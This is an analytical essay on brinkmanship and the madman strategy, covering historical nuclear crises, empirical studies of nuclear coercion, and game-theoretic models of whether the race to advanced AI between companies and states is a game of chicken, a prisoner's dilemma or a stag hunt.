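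B will hold out if he thinks the chance that his challenger is reckless is below 18 per cent when he would lose 10 in a crash, or below 40 per cent when he would lose 4. These are the same limits as in the icy-road case. If every bluffer challenged, only one challenger in ten would be reckless, so B would always hold out and bluffing would fail. If no bluffers challenged, B would always yield, so a bluffer could challenge without risk. In equilibrium, just enough bluffers challenge to make holding out and yielding equally good for B. He holds out half the time, which leaves bluffers no better or worse off on average than if they had not challenged.

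| In equilibrium | Crash costs B 10 | Crash costs B 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffers who challenge | 50% | 17% |
| Chance that B faces a challenge | 55% | 25% |
| Challengers who are reckless | 18% | 40% |
| B wins, once challenged | 41% | 30% |
| Crash, once challenged | 9% | 20% |
| Crash, counting peaceful cases too | 5% | 5% |

When B fears the crash less, he gains by scaring off most of the bluffers. The remaining challengers are more dangerous on average, so he wins a smaller share of the contests that happen. Someone who studied only those contests might conclude that his resolve had hurt him. Powell's stronger finding, that a more resolved state may do worse overall, depends on the richer uncertainty in his game.

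An existing reputation for recklessness can also be more effective than any display of it. If one in five A players were reckless, the more fearful B would yield to every challenge, and all the A players who were bluffing would benefit from the few who weren't.

Kenkel and Schram (2024) used a method that covers a wide variety of bargaining games and found that more resolved actors broadly take greater risks and do better. But they also found that when resolve makes a state readier to compete by limited means as well, the more resolved state may choose the less risky measures. An opponent who judges resolve only by how much danger a state creates will therefore sometimes mistake the more resolved state for the less resolved one.

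### Does it help to raise the risk faster?

A driver who wants to look reckless might speed up. In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) studied the equivalent move in a crisis between states and called his result the neutrality of escalation. As Powell explains it, the risk that states run in equilibrium doesn't depend on how quickly the crisis becomes dangerous, because they drop out sooner if it becomes dangerous faster.

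Suppose a state will accept a total risk of 15 per cent. It quits after fifteen days if the risk climbs by one percentage point a day, and after three days if it climbs by five. Its opponent adjusts in the same way, so the speed of the climb changes neither who wins nor the chance of disaster. Powell attributes this to states caring about risk and not about time.

This requires strong assumptions. In Powell's version, the states can't change the pace of the crisis and can only choose when to leave. The values of winning, losing and disaster stay the same throughout, so waiting doesn't in itself make any outcome worse. The states must agree about how fast the risk is rising, and it must rise smoothly enough for each to leave at the point it prefers. A sudden jump from 10 to 30 per cent would pass one driver's limit of 18 per cent without reaching the other's limit of 40 per cent. According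 to O'Neill, Powell's models also examine how the size of the steps in escalation affects the likelihood of war.

When a state can choose the pace, its choice may be a signal. Powell left that case out because it would make the mathematics much more complicated.

### Displays over AI

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the difficulty of making binding agreements, raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Hidden resolve is a problem among companies too, since a company's rivals can't look up how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept.

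Suppose the head of an AI company says there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and keeps building. If he means it, and thinks stopping would avoid the danger, his critical risk is above 20 per cent. But a competitor who privately puts the chance at 1 per cent could say and do the same. An alarming figure may even come more readily from a cautious actor, because someone who wants everybody to show restraint has good reason to publicise the danger. By Trager's argument, a blunter statement, such as that the company would race even if disaster were likely, carries some weight because lawmakers, customers and staff might react badly to it. Few cautious companies would risk that reaction for a bluff, though a reckless one might not want to risk it either.

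Irreversible spending on chips and data centres is harder to fake, but it is closer to Slantchev's mobilisation than to burning money. The equipment improves the buyer's chances in the race and may earn a profit even outside it. A company may buy it because it values the prize highly, thinks the danger is small, or expects customers, so a rival learns little about its tolerance for disaster. The owner can also hold back later and use the same machines to run existing products. Debt is a better commitment. If a company has borrowed against the income from its next model, the lenders will want their money even if the company decides that the model is too dangerous to release. Kenkel and Schram's exception also matters here, because a very determined company with plenty of money may be able to compete by outspending its rivals without cutting corners on safety.

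A company that drops a safety pledge gives itself more freedom rather than committing itself to race. If it had promised to pause under certain conditions, it can now race under those conditions without damaging its reputation, but it can still pause. Dropping the pledge brings a burst of criticism and perhaps some resignations, which a cautious company could also accept if it feared being left behind. Still, a company that was certain it would pause would have little reason to drop the pledge. Dropping it is therefore evidence that the company might race where the pledge would have forbidden it, but not that the company is indifferent to catastrophe.

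A public promise never to slow down can bind the person who makes it only if somebody will punish them for breaking it. A president who has vowed to beat a foreign rival might lose votes at the next election for backing down. The head of a company who slows down after a frightening test might be praised for it, so the penalty would be small, and a small penalty can be worse than none, as the drivers found. A contract that made the company pay its investors a ruinous sum for any delay would be much more convincing, and an automated system that nobody could overrule might be more convincing still. But a cautious company could sign the same contract, so the rival would learn that the company was unlikely to stop and might still be wrong about why.

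An informed actor could best show that it is reckless rather than cautious by openly taking a step that both it and its rival believe to be dangerous, such as continuing to train a model after tests that alarmed both companies' engineers. A cautious company would be reluctant to copy this because it would be exposing itself to the same disaster. But the rival has to know about the tests, which usually happen in private, and agree about what they mean. Otherwise it may decide that the company is only optimistic about the risk. Nalebuff's result doesn't transfer easily to AI either, because nobody knows how the risk rises as models improve, and going faster may leave less time for safety research and so raise the total danger.

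Companies also have a motive to hide reckless behaviour. Fearon observed that governments sometimes conceal their willingness to fight because they don't want to look like the aggressor. An AI company that wanted to convince its rivals it was reckless would have to let regulators see the same evidence.

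## Has appearing reckless worked in international crises?

Richard Nixon became president in 1969 hoping to end the Vietnam War on good terms. In a passage that McManus quotes, his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, later recalled that Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Aides would let slip that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. He called this his Madman Theory. More generally, a madman strategy is an attempt to win concessions by seeming irrational or indifferent to disaster.

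### Nixon's secret alert

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri used newly declassified documents to show that Nixon tried the idea in October 1969. He put American nuclear forces on alert to signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. The alert, which very few Americans knew about, began on 10 October and lasted for the rest of the month. Crews dispersed nuclear-armed fighters to civilian airports, and commanders received no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005), a column that relies on Sagan and Suri. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons also flew patterns near the Soviet border for three days running.

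Nixon seems to have gained nothing by appearing reckless. A commentary from Tufts University, drawing on several first-hand and scholarly accounts, concludes that his madman strategy won no concessions. The United States did not sign a peace agreement with North Vietnam until January 1973. Sagan and Suri have called the strategy ineffective, partly because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, apparently did not understand what Nixon was trying to tell him. They have also called it dangerous, because moving nuclear forces around makes accidents more likely.

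Military commanders made Nixon's message harder for the Soviets to read. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how the commanders fought some of his orders, ignored others, and carried out others with extra vigour where that suited their own organisations. The alert the Soviets observed therefore reflected the commanders' interests as well as Nixon's intentions. Schelling thought that a threat could gain force from a real danger of events slipping out of control, and the alert probably created one. But such a danger wins concessions only if the other side knows which concession would end it.

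It isn't certain that the alert was about Vietnam. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain it. Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet troops that year. No strike came, so a researcher compiling a list of nuclear signals could count the alert as either a failure to coerce Hanoi or a success in deterring Moscow.

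### Khrushchev and Berlin

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, was better at seeming unstable. In November 1958 he threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end American, British and French military access to West Berlin within six months. The Western powers would have to leave or risk a war.

McManus used Western officials' private remarks to find out what they thought of Khrushchev. Diplomats had noticed that he shouted and drank heavily. In 1956 Dulles, the US Secretary of State, had told the National Security Council that Khrushchev could act without calculating the consequences. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, called him a madman like Hitler. But few thought he wanted Berlin regardless of the consequences. The British ambassador in Moscow pointed out that he had a normal family life and had lost a son in the Second World War. Officials worried instead that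 he might lash out if the West humiliated him.

The British thought this likely enough to justify concessions, including recognising East Germany and negotiating new terms of access. President Eisenhower regretted that the United States had committed itself so heavily to West Berlin, but he thought that backing down would badly damage the country's reputation, and he accepted some risk of war. Khrushchev disavowed the ultimatum in September 1959. His display had worked on the more cautious of his two opponents, as the theory would predict, but it did him little good because the other held firm.

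Khrushchev's act also became less convincing. A State Department report of March 1959 argued that his mood swings were strategic. Nixon, then vice president, visited Moscow that July and concluded that they were feigned.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists have also compared many cases, rather than studying them one at a time. Most of this research concerns nuclear weapons rather than reckless leaders, but it is relevant because a state that backs a demand with a nuclear threat has to persuade its target that it might accept a catastrophe. If nuclear states regularly got their way, brinkmanship would be a likely explanation.

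In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 episodes (242 challenger-target pairs) between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states threatened force if another state refused a demand. They counted a threat as successful if the challenger got what it wanted without large-scale military action. Threats by nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats by other states, even when the challenger had nuclear superiority. Their earlier paper, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), analyzed similar data and also found no advantage for nuclear states, even after accounting for how states choose which threats to make.

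Their reasons are that a government can't take a city with a nuclear weapon without ruining it, that using one would bring sanctions and isolation, and that a state making demands of another rarely has its own survival at stake. Britain's arsenal did not persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and America's did not free the hostages in Tehran in 1979.

Schelling argued that a state can raise the risk of war without threatening to start one. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders seldom do this, because they dislike giving up control, and that they often accept a political defeat instead. If few of the governments in their data practised brinkmanship, the low success rate of those governments' threats doesn't show that brinkmanship fails.

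Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, came to the opposite conclusion. In a memo for the Stanton Foundation, he describes 54 nuclear crises in which nuclear superiority was strongly associated with victory, even after he controlled for conventional forces and selection into crises. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, an essay by Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge published by the MIT Center for International Studies, compares a stronger state to the driver of a larger car, who has less to fear from a collision. In a game of chicken, superiority therefore raises the state's critical risk.

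Kroenig found no support for the idea that the side with more at stake wins. This counts against the theory, because caring more about the prize should raise a player's critical risk, just as fearing the crash less does. But stakes are much harder to measure than warheads, so the theory may still be right.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a victory. Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior database, a standard collection that records the winner of each crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, Belgian paratroopers in American transport planes rescued civilians whom Congolese rebels had taken hostage. Moscow denounced the rescue, and the database records the episode as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had tried to coerce the other. Kroenig, writing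 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, defended the database as one that scholars have long accepted and said that his result survived a wide variety of checks. Good Authority's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail* reports the historian Frank Gavin's complaint that both camps' studies suffer from coding errors and selection effects.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if it didn't get one. They found ten such threats since 1945, two of which barely qualified. Three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, a Soviet threat to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides got something. None of the three is usually described as a case of a leader seeming insane. The success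 rate is also very uncertain with so few cases. If the threats were independent draws from one population, three successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that looking for a general success rate for nuclear threats is misguided. Governments that know they may face such a threat can give way before one is made. Those that don't are about as committed as their opponents, so nobody can predict the winner from the size of the arsenals or the stakes, and the result depends on how the two sides signal during the crisis. Japan in 1945 was different because it didn't know about the bomb and had no chance to give way early. The version that *Security Studies* published in June keeps this argument.

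### Why a reckless actor cannot reassure

Adolf Hitler is the most successful madman in McManus's cases. In September 1938 Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had called him half mad that month and was sure that refusing would mean war. But Hitler had also told Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain and several colleagues believed him, or at least hoped it was true. (McManus suspects that Chamberlain exaggerated his trust to win the others over.) Six months later Hitler occupied Prague, and when he invaded Poland in September 1939, Britain and France declared war. He was no less frightening, but they no longer believed that a concession would satisfy him.

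Every coercive threat includes a promise that the target will be safe if it complies. Seeming reckless makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. On the icy road, B yields once the danger of holding out exceeds 18 per cent, but that threshold applies only if yielding makes him safe, which it doesn't if A is so erratic that he may hit B anyway.

| Chance of a crash if B yields | B yields only if the chance of a crash from holding out is above |
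|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 59% |

Suppose B gives way to A because he expects a 20 per cent chance of a crash if he defies A and none if he complies. If A then acquires a wilder reputation, and B puts the two chances at 40 and 30 per cent, B holds out. Defying A is now twice as dangerous, but complying reduces the risk of a crash by only 10 percentage points instead of 20.

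McManus therefore adds a distinction to Ellsberg's two kinds of madman. A leader may seem mad about everything, or only about a particular issue or when provoked. In the last two cases, the opponent can expect peace after giving way. She argues that seeming mad about one issue helps most, that seeming mad only when provoked helps somewhat less because nobody can be sure what it will lead to, and that seeming mad about everything does harm.

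Her other two cases are of the harmful kind. British intelligence analysts thought Saddam Hussein was rational but liked taking risks and constantly sought to expand his power. Officials under George W. Bush largely agreed and concluded that only removing Saddam would bring lasting peace. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but this concession did not save him. Ronald Reagan's officials thought Muammar al-Qaddafi, the Libyan leader, might lash out without provocation. They approved covert operations to remove him, and in 1986 American aircraft bombed a compound that contained his home. The White House had prepared a statement in case the bombing killed him.

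McManus doesn't claim that these perceptions alone caused the outcomes, and her four leaders, one of each type, can illustrate her argument but not test it. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2019) reports the first large-sample test. It measures each leader's reputation for madness from news reports and compares it with general deterrence, meaning how well a leader discourages other states from challenging him at all, and with success in crises once they had begun. A reputation for madness weakened deterrence and was sometimes harmful in crises too, though there it could help under certain conditions. The analysis suggests that the harm comes from the difficulty of promising peace. A later CEIBS seminar abstract, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox*, adds that this difficulty is greatest when the reputation is very strong.

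### Evidence from surveys

Because researchers can't randomly make real leaders seem mad, some vary the description of a leader in a survey and compare how people respond. *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) reports five such experiments. Perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also hurt them significantly at home, which could cancel the gains. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman strategy than most earlier work had found. The experiments avoid much of the confounding in the historical record, but respondents lose nothing if they decide to hold out.

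Those consequences could also make the display more credible by Fearon's test, if a sane leader wouldn't accept them. But domestic opponents may restrain or remove a leader who seems mad, and a foreign adversary who expects this to happen has a reason to wait.

Threats can work on voters too. In *Weapons of Mass Deterrence*, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2026) surveyed Germans about military aid to Ukraine, which Russia has tried to discourage with nuclear threats. Large shares of the public found the threats credible, and those people were much less willing to send modern weapons. The researchers could do little to change how credible people found the threats, so opposition to sending weapons may have come first and shaped what people said about the danger. Other survey experiments, summarised in National Affairs' *Credible Threats*, found that automating a nuclear threat can make it more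 credible.

Governments have been harder to influence. Perkovich (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses nuclear threats made since the invasion of Ukraine, including Russian threats that German researchers catalogued in a 257-page index. Perkovich finds that many attempts to manipulate the fear of nuclear war fail.

### Trump's second term

Donald Trump has praised unpredictability for years. McManus notes that in 2019 he took credit for bringing North Korea to the bargaining table with an approach that others had called crazy. The talks did not end North Korea's nuclear programme. The evidence from his second term is still mostly commentary, most of it unfavourable.

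Seitz and Talmadge reviewed the record of madman strategies in 2020 and later applied their findings to Trump in a Lawfare essay. Opponents often miss the message, disbelieve it, or believe it but doubt that giving in will bring them peace. Reputations also form early in a leader's time in office, so a leader who has sometimes weighed the costs will struggle to persuade anyone later that he ignores them.

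Trump has an additional problem because he advertises the method. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion piece about the conflict with Iran, observes that he does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. It also describes repeated claims of impending peace followed by more fighting. That pattern might make his threats more believable, but it would make his promises less believable.

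Spotmedia's *Why the madman theory doesn't help Trump* argues that Trump's threats over Greenland strained NATO without producing compliance, and that India responded to tariff threats by moving closer to China and the European Union. In the two-driver game, the target can only yield or crash, but these examples suggest that a target with other partners can also reduce its dealings with the reckless player. However, commentators choose their examples, and a government that has quietly given way has little reason to say so.

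### Why the record is hard to read

Records of crises leave out cases where a neighbour never presses a claim because it fears a reckless leader. McManus's measure of general deterrence partly addresses this problem, because these successes should show up as fewer challenges. She found that leaders with a reputation for madness did worse on this measure, though it would still miss some private concessions.

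Leaders also choose when to appear reckless. Nixon tried it after Hanoi had refused for months to make concessions at the Paris peace talks, so his was a hard case from the start. If other leaders also try it only when ordinary pressure has failed, its success rate will be low even if it helps.

A leader's reputation for madness depends partly on who is judging him. Bill Clinton's officials thought that Saddam Hussein wanted above all to stay in power and that threats could deter him, while George W. Bush's officials thought they had to remove him. Journalists may also be quicker to call a leader mad once he is quarrelling with their own country, in which case part of the link between reputed madness and conflict would come from conflict causing the reputation.

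These problems could hide a modest advantage, but they are less likely to hide a large one. If appearing reckless reliably made frightened governments back down, we would expect clear successes besides Hitler's.

### When there are few rounds and the crash is final

A contest over advanced AI might have only a few decisive moments, and a catastrophe could be irreversible. Western officials took about three years to start suspecting that Khrushchev was acting. AI companies and governments may have less time to tell whether a reckless actor is bluffing, which would help bluffers but also make collisions more likely with actors that mean what they say.

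Past crises reveal little about the danger of appearing reckless, because none has ended in nuclear war. According to Downes and Glaser, Kroenig's published comparisons of nuclear-armed opponents come from 20 crises. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 36 per cent chance of getting through all 20 without one. The record is therefore compatible with a risk too high to justify a few diplomatic victories, and a high rate of wins does little to recommend the strategy if the first crash ends the contest.

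The promise problem carries over to AI most directly, and may be worse there. A driver who swerves is normally out of danger, but a company that restrains itself may still suffer whatever catastrophe a reckless rival causes. If the rival's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not the company yields, yielding makes the company no safer. The more a company convinces its competitors that it would build a dangerous system whatever the tests showed, the less reason they have to think that dropping out would protect them.

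## Is the contest over advanced AI a game of chicken?

Unlike a driver who swerves, an AI developer that holds back can still suffer a catastrophe. Its best choice therefore depends on how dangerous the contest is when only one side races and how much danger a second racer adds. With the same prize and the same fear of disaster, different levels of these two risks can produce chicken or any of three other games.

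Suppose that A and B are informed actors who must each choose whether to race or restrain. Winning is worth 1 point and losing is worth −1. If both restrain, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe each gets 0 on average. In a catastrophe, each gets −10, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is *p1* if one side races and *p2* if both do.

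| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −1 − 9*p1*, 1 − 11*p1* |
| **A races** | 1 − 11*p1*, −1 − 9*p1* | −10*p2*, −10*p2* |

A lone racer gets 1 point with probability 1 − *p1* and loses 10 with probability *p1*, so its expected payoff is 1 − 11*p1*. The other cells work the same way.

If B restrains, A should race when 1 − 11*p1* is positive, which means *p1* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If B races, A can turn a loss into an even chance by racing too. That gains A 1 point if nothing goes wrong, but it also raises the chance of losing 10. Racing is better when 1 − *p1* is greater than 10 times the extra danger from a second racer, *p2* − *p1*. So if one racer creates a 5 per cent danger, A should race too when doing so adds less than 9.5 percentage points.

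| Danger with one racer, two racers | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, 25% | 0 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −2.5 | Chicken |
| 15%, 20% | 0 | −0.65 | −2.35 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 15%, 40% | 0 | −0.65 | −2.35 | −4 | Restraint always best |

If the danger is 5 per cent whether one side races or both do, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 0.45 rather than 0 if its rival holds back, and −0.5 rather than −1.45 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get −0.5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

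If a second racer raises the danger from 5 to 25 per cent, racing alone still yields 0.45 points, but racing against another racer yields −2.5, which is worse than losing. So each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does, as in chicken.

If the danger is 15 per cent when one side races and 20 per cent when both do, even a lone racer expects a net loss, so neither side wants to race if the other holds back. But if the other is racing anyway, an even chance of winning is worth an extra 5 points of danger. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, though both sides prefer restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may each run off after a rabbit if they doubt the others.

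At 15 and 40 per cent, racing is a mistake whether or not the other side races. A lone racer expects a net loss, and a second racer adds so much danger that it would do better to let the first one win.

### What a false reputation is worth

Now suppose A would lose 10 points in a catastrophe, but B believes A would lose only 2, perhaps because A has worked hard to seem indifferent. In all four cases, an actor that would lose only 2 does best to race whatever its rival does. B therefore expects A to race and has to decide how to respond.

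| Danger with one racer, two racers | B's response | A's payoff without the reputation | A's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | Races, as it would anyway | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5%, 25% | Restrains | 0 | 0.45 |
| 15%, 20% | Races | 0 | −2 |
| 15%, 40% | Restrains, as it would anyway | 0 | 0 |

In chicken, if B expects A to race, B restrains, because it would rather lose 1.45 than 2.5. A then races alone and gets 0.45, compared with 0 in a draw, where both restrain. But a draw isn't stable, so A might otherwise have got less than 0, and its gain may be larger than 0.45. In the mixed equilibrium, each side races 30 per cent of the time and gets −0.44 on average, and if B had raced alone, A would have got −1.45.

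In the stag hunt, the same reputation harms A. B was restraining because it expected A to restrain. Once B expects A to race, it races too, because racing gives it −2 and restraining gives it −2.35. A never wanted a race, but it now races for the same reason. Both get −2 instead of 0, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20 per cent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B would race anyway, so A's reputation changes nothing. In the last case, B would restrain anyway. If A is only pretending to be reckless, it restrains too, because racing alone would give it −0.65. A genuinely reckless actor does better. If A would lose only 2 points in a catastrophe, racing alone would be worth 0.55 to it, and B would still restrain.

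A false reputation for recklessness helps A only if B would give way to a racer and A would like to race alone. Of the four games, only chicken meets both conditions.

The effect of a reckless display also depends on how far B believes it. In chicken, B restrains once it thinks the chance that A will race is above 30 per cent (B's critical risk). In the stag hunt, B restrains until it thinks that chance is above 65 per cent. B would therefore restrain in both games if it only half believed the display, but a fully convincing display would bring on a race in the stag hunt.

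### How much must competition add to the danger?

The contest is a game of chicken only if racing is fairly safe when one side does it and much less safe when both do. With a catastrophe worth −10, the risk of it must be below 9 per cent when one side races. If that risk is 5 per cent, the risk when both race must be above 14.5 per cent.

Two equally risky, independent projects never produce a game of chicken. If each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75 per cent, which isn't enough to make B drop out of the race. B would drop out only if each project's risk were above 10 per cent, but A would then no longer want to race alone. The conclusion is the same whatever payoff is assigned to a catastrophe.

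Competition must therefore make each project more dangerous than it would be alone, for example because both sides hurry and skip tests. The increase needn't be enormous. If each project's risk rises from 5 per cent to just over 7.5 per cent, their combined risk exceeds 14.5 per cent. But if only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, the winner's risk has to nearly triple to reach that level.

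Whether the AI contest is a game of chicken depends partly on where the danger comes from. If the danger comes mostly from the technology, because nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a second racer adds little to it and the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If the danger comes mostly from haste, the game could be chicken.

### Why do the published models disagree?

None of the main published models of the race produces a game of chicken, and most leave out the extra danger when both sides race. The simplest is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND research organisation. Two countries can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate, and one of them is certain to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in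 most mental work. Acceleration imposes a fixed expected loss on both countries, which is the same whether one or both accelerate.

The type of game depends on how much a country expects to gain by accelerating against a slower rival. Suppose accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, and first place is worth 2 points more than second. Accelerating then gains it 0.6 points (30 per cent of 2). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 0.6, and above that it is what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt.

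Chicken can't arise in this model under ordinary conditions. Once the rival has accelerated, the shared cost is already there, and a country can improve its chances by accelerating too without adding to that cost. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues list conditions under which chicken could occur, such as a negative cost of acceleration, and call them generally unrealistic. But they also note, as a limitation of the model, that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If the second country to accelerate adds a further cost, the game is chicken whenever the 0.6 points gained by accelerating are more than the first cost and less than the second.

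They also study a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. This makes restraint easier to sustain. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and a country would gain 0.45 points by being the only one to accelerate, careful development has to earn only 0.05 points more per round than acceleration to remove the incentive to accelerate.

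*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, can stop any other. Only the winner's system can then cause a catastrophe, so the danger is the same with one racer as with two. In the table of payoffs above, *p1* then equals *p2*, which leaves only two possible games, a prisoner's dilemma below a crossover point and a stag hunt above it.

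The crossover depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning. It is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good. The post partly answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a country that stopped would be defenceless if its rival succeeded. The author replies that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose.

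That is correct, but a worse loss still makes restraint more fragile. In the stag hunt above, B restrains as long as it thinks the chance that A will race is below 65 per cent. If losing were worth −3 instead of −1, the game would still be a stag hunt, but B would restrain only if it put that chance below 34 per cent. Ash's fear therefore matters because, although the better equilibrium remains, each side is quicker to abandon it and to react to a rival's reckless talk.

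The size of the catastrophe relative to the prize is also open to argument. One reader of the post pointed out that an individual leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. To that leader, winning might be nearly as good as catastrophe would be bad, and the crossover would be close to 50 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. In the four-case model, an actor races alone at a 20 per cent risk only if a catastrophe is less than four times as bad as winning is good.

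Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the danger is well past the crossover. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Both states would rather restrain together than race, but each would race if the other did. They regard the preference for joint restraint as extreme, because a race is so dangerous, and add that their analysis would hold even if it were mild. They count war between great powers among the dangers. A state that races alone could provoke an attack from a frightened rival, which is a reason to think *p1* is large even if the technology itself turns out to be manageable.

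Their argument doesn't rule out the last of the four cases, in which restraint is best even against a racer. If war were much more likely when both states raced than when only one did, a state might do better to let its rival go ahead. Katzke and Futerman assume instead that it is better to race against a racer.

#### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state, the frontrunner, a better chance of winning than the other, the laggard. Each state can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk from a state's own win but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all race a safe loss is worth 0. They find four "worlds", depending on the size of the lead and the cost of a catastrophe.

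In the world called Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, which of the first three worlds they are in depends on how the harm of a catastrophe compares with the value of a safe win. Under the paper's formulas, they are in Preemption if the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, in Trust up to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony beyond that. The −10 in the four-case model is equivalent to 4.5 on this scale, which is in Trust.

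Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, looks like a game of chicken that the laggard has won. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The frontrunner could restore its lead by racing too, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from under 6 per cent to 15 per cent. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good, the frontrunner prefers to keep pausing.

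But the frontrunner would also pause if the laggard paused, because it is already likely to win and has little to gain from extra danger. The laggard therefore benefits from racing while the frontrunner pauses out of fear, but looking reckless adds nothing to that benefit.

None of the four worlds is a game of chicken, and the formulas show that none could be, however bad a catastrophe would be. The reason is much the same as in the LessWrong post. The danger depends on how careful the winner was, and if one of two equal states races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 per cent of the time. One racer creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a second raises it only to 15 per cent.

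Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence may serve a state's own interests, and that the conditions for one may be closer than most people assume. For the second claim, they cite growing fear of losing control of AI, as shown by open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than their model, because a poll of citizens doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against victory. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

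#### When nobody can stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. His players are already in a race and must decide when to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays for development and collects the prize if the system is safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

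A catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. Suppose that development costs 0.1, a system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 10. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 0.11, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 1.22. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100, the first figure would stay at 0.11 and the second would rise to 11.2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

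The harm from a catastrophe also cancels out in the four-case model when a second racer adds no danger. A player whose rival is racing then gains 1 − *p1* by racing too, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a government that does not attack normally survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

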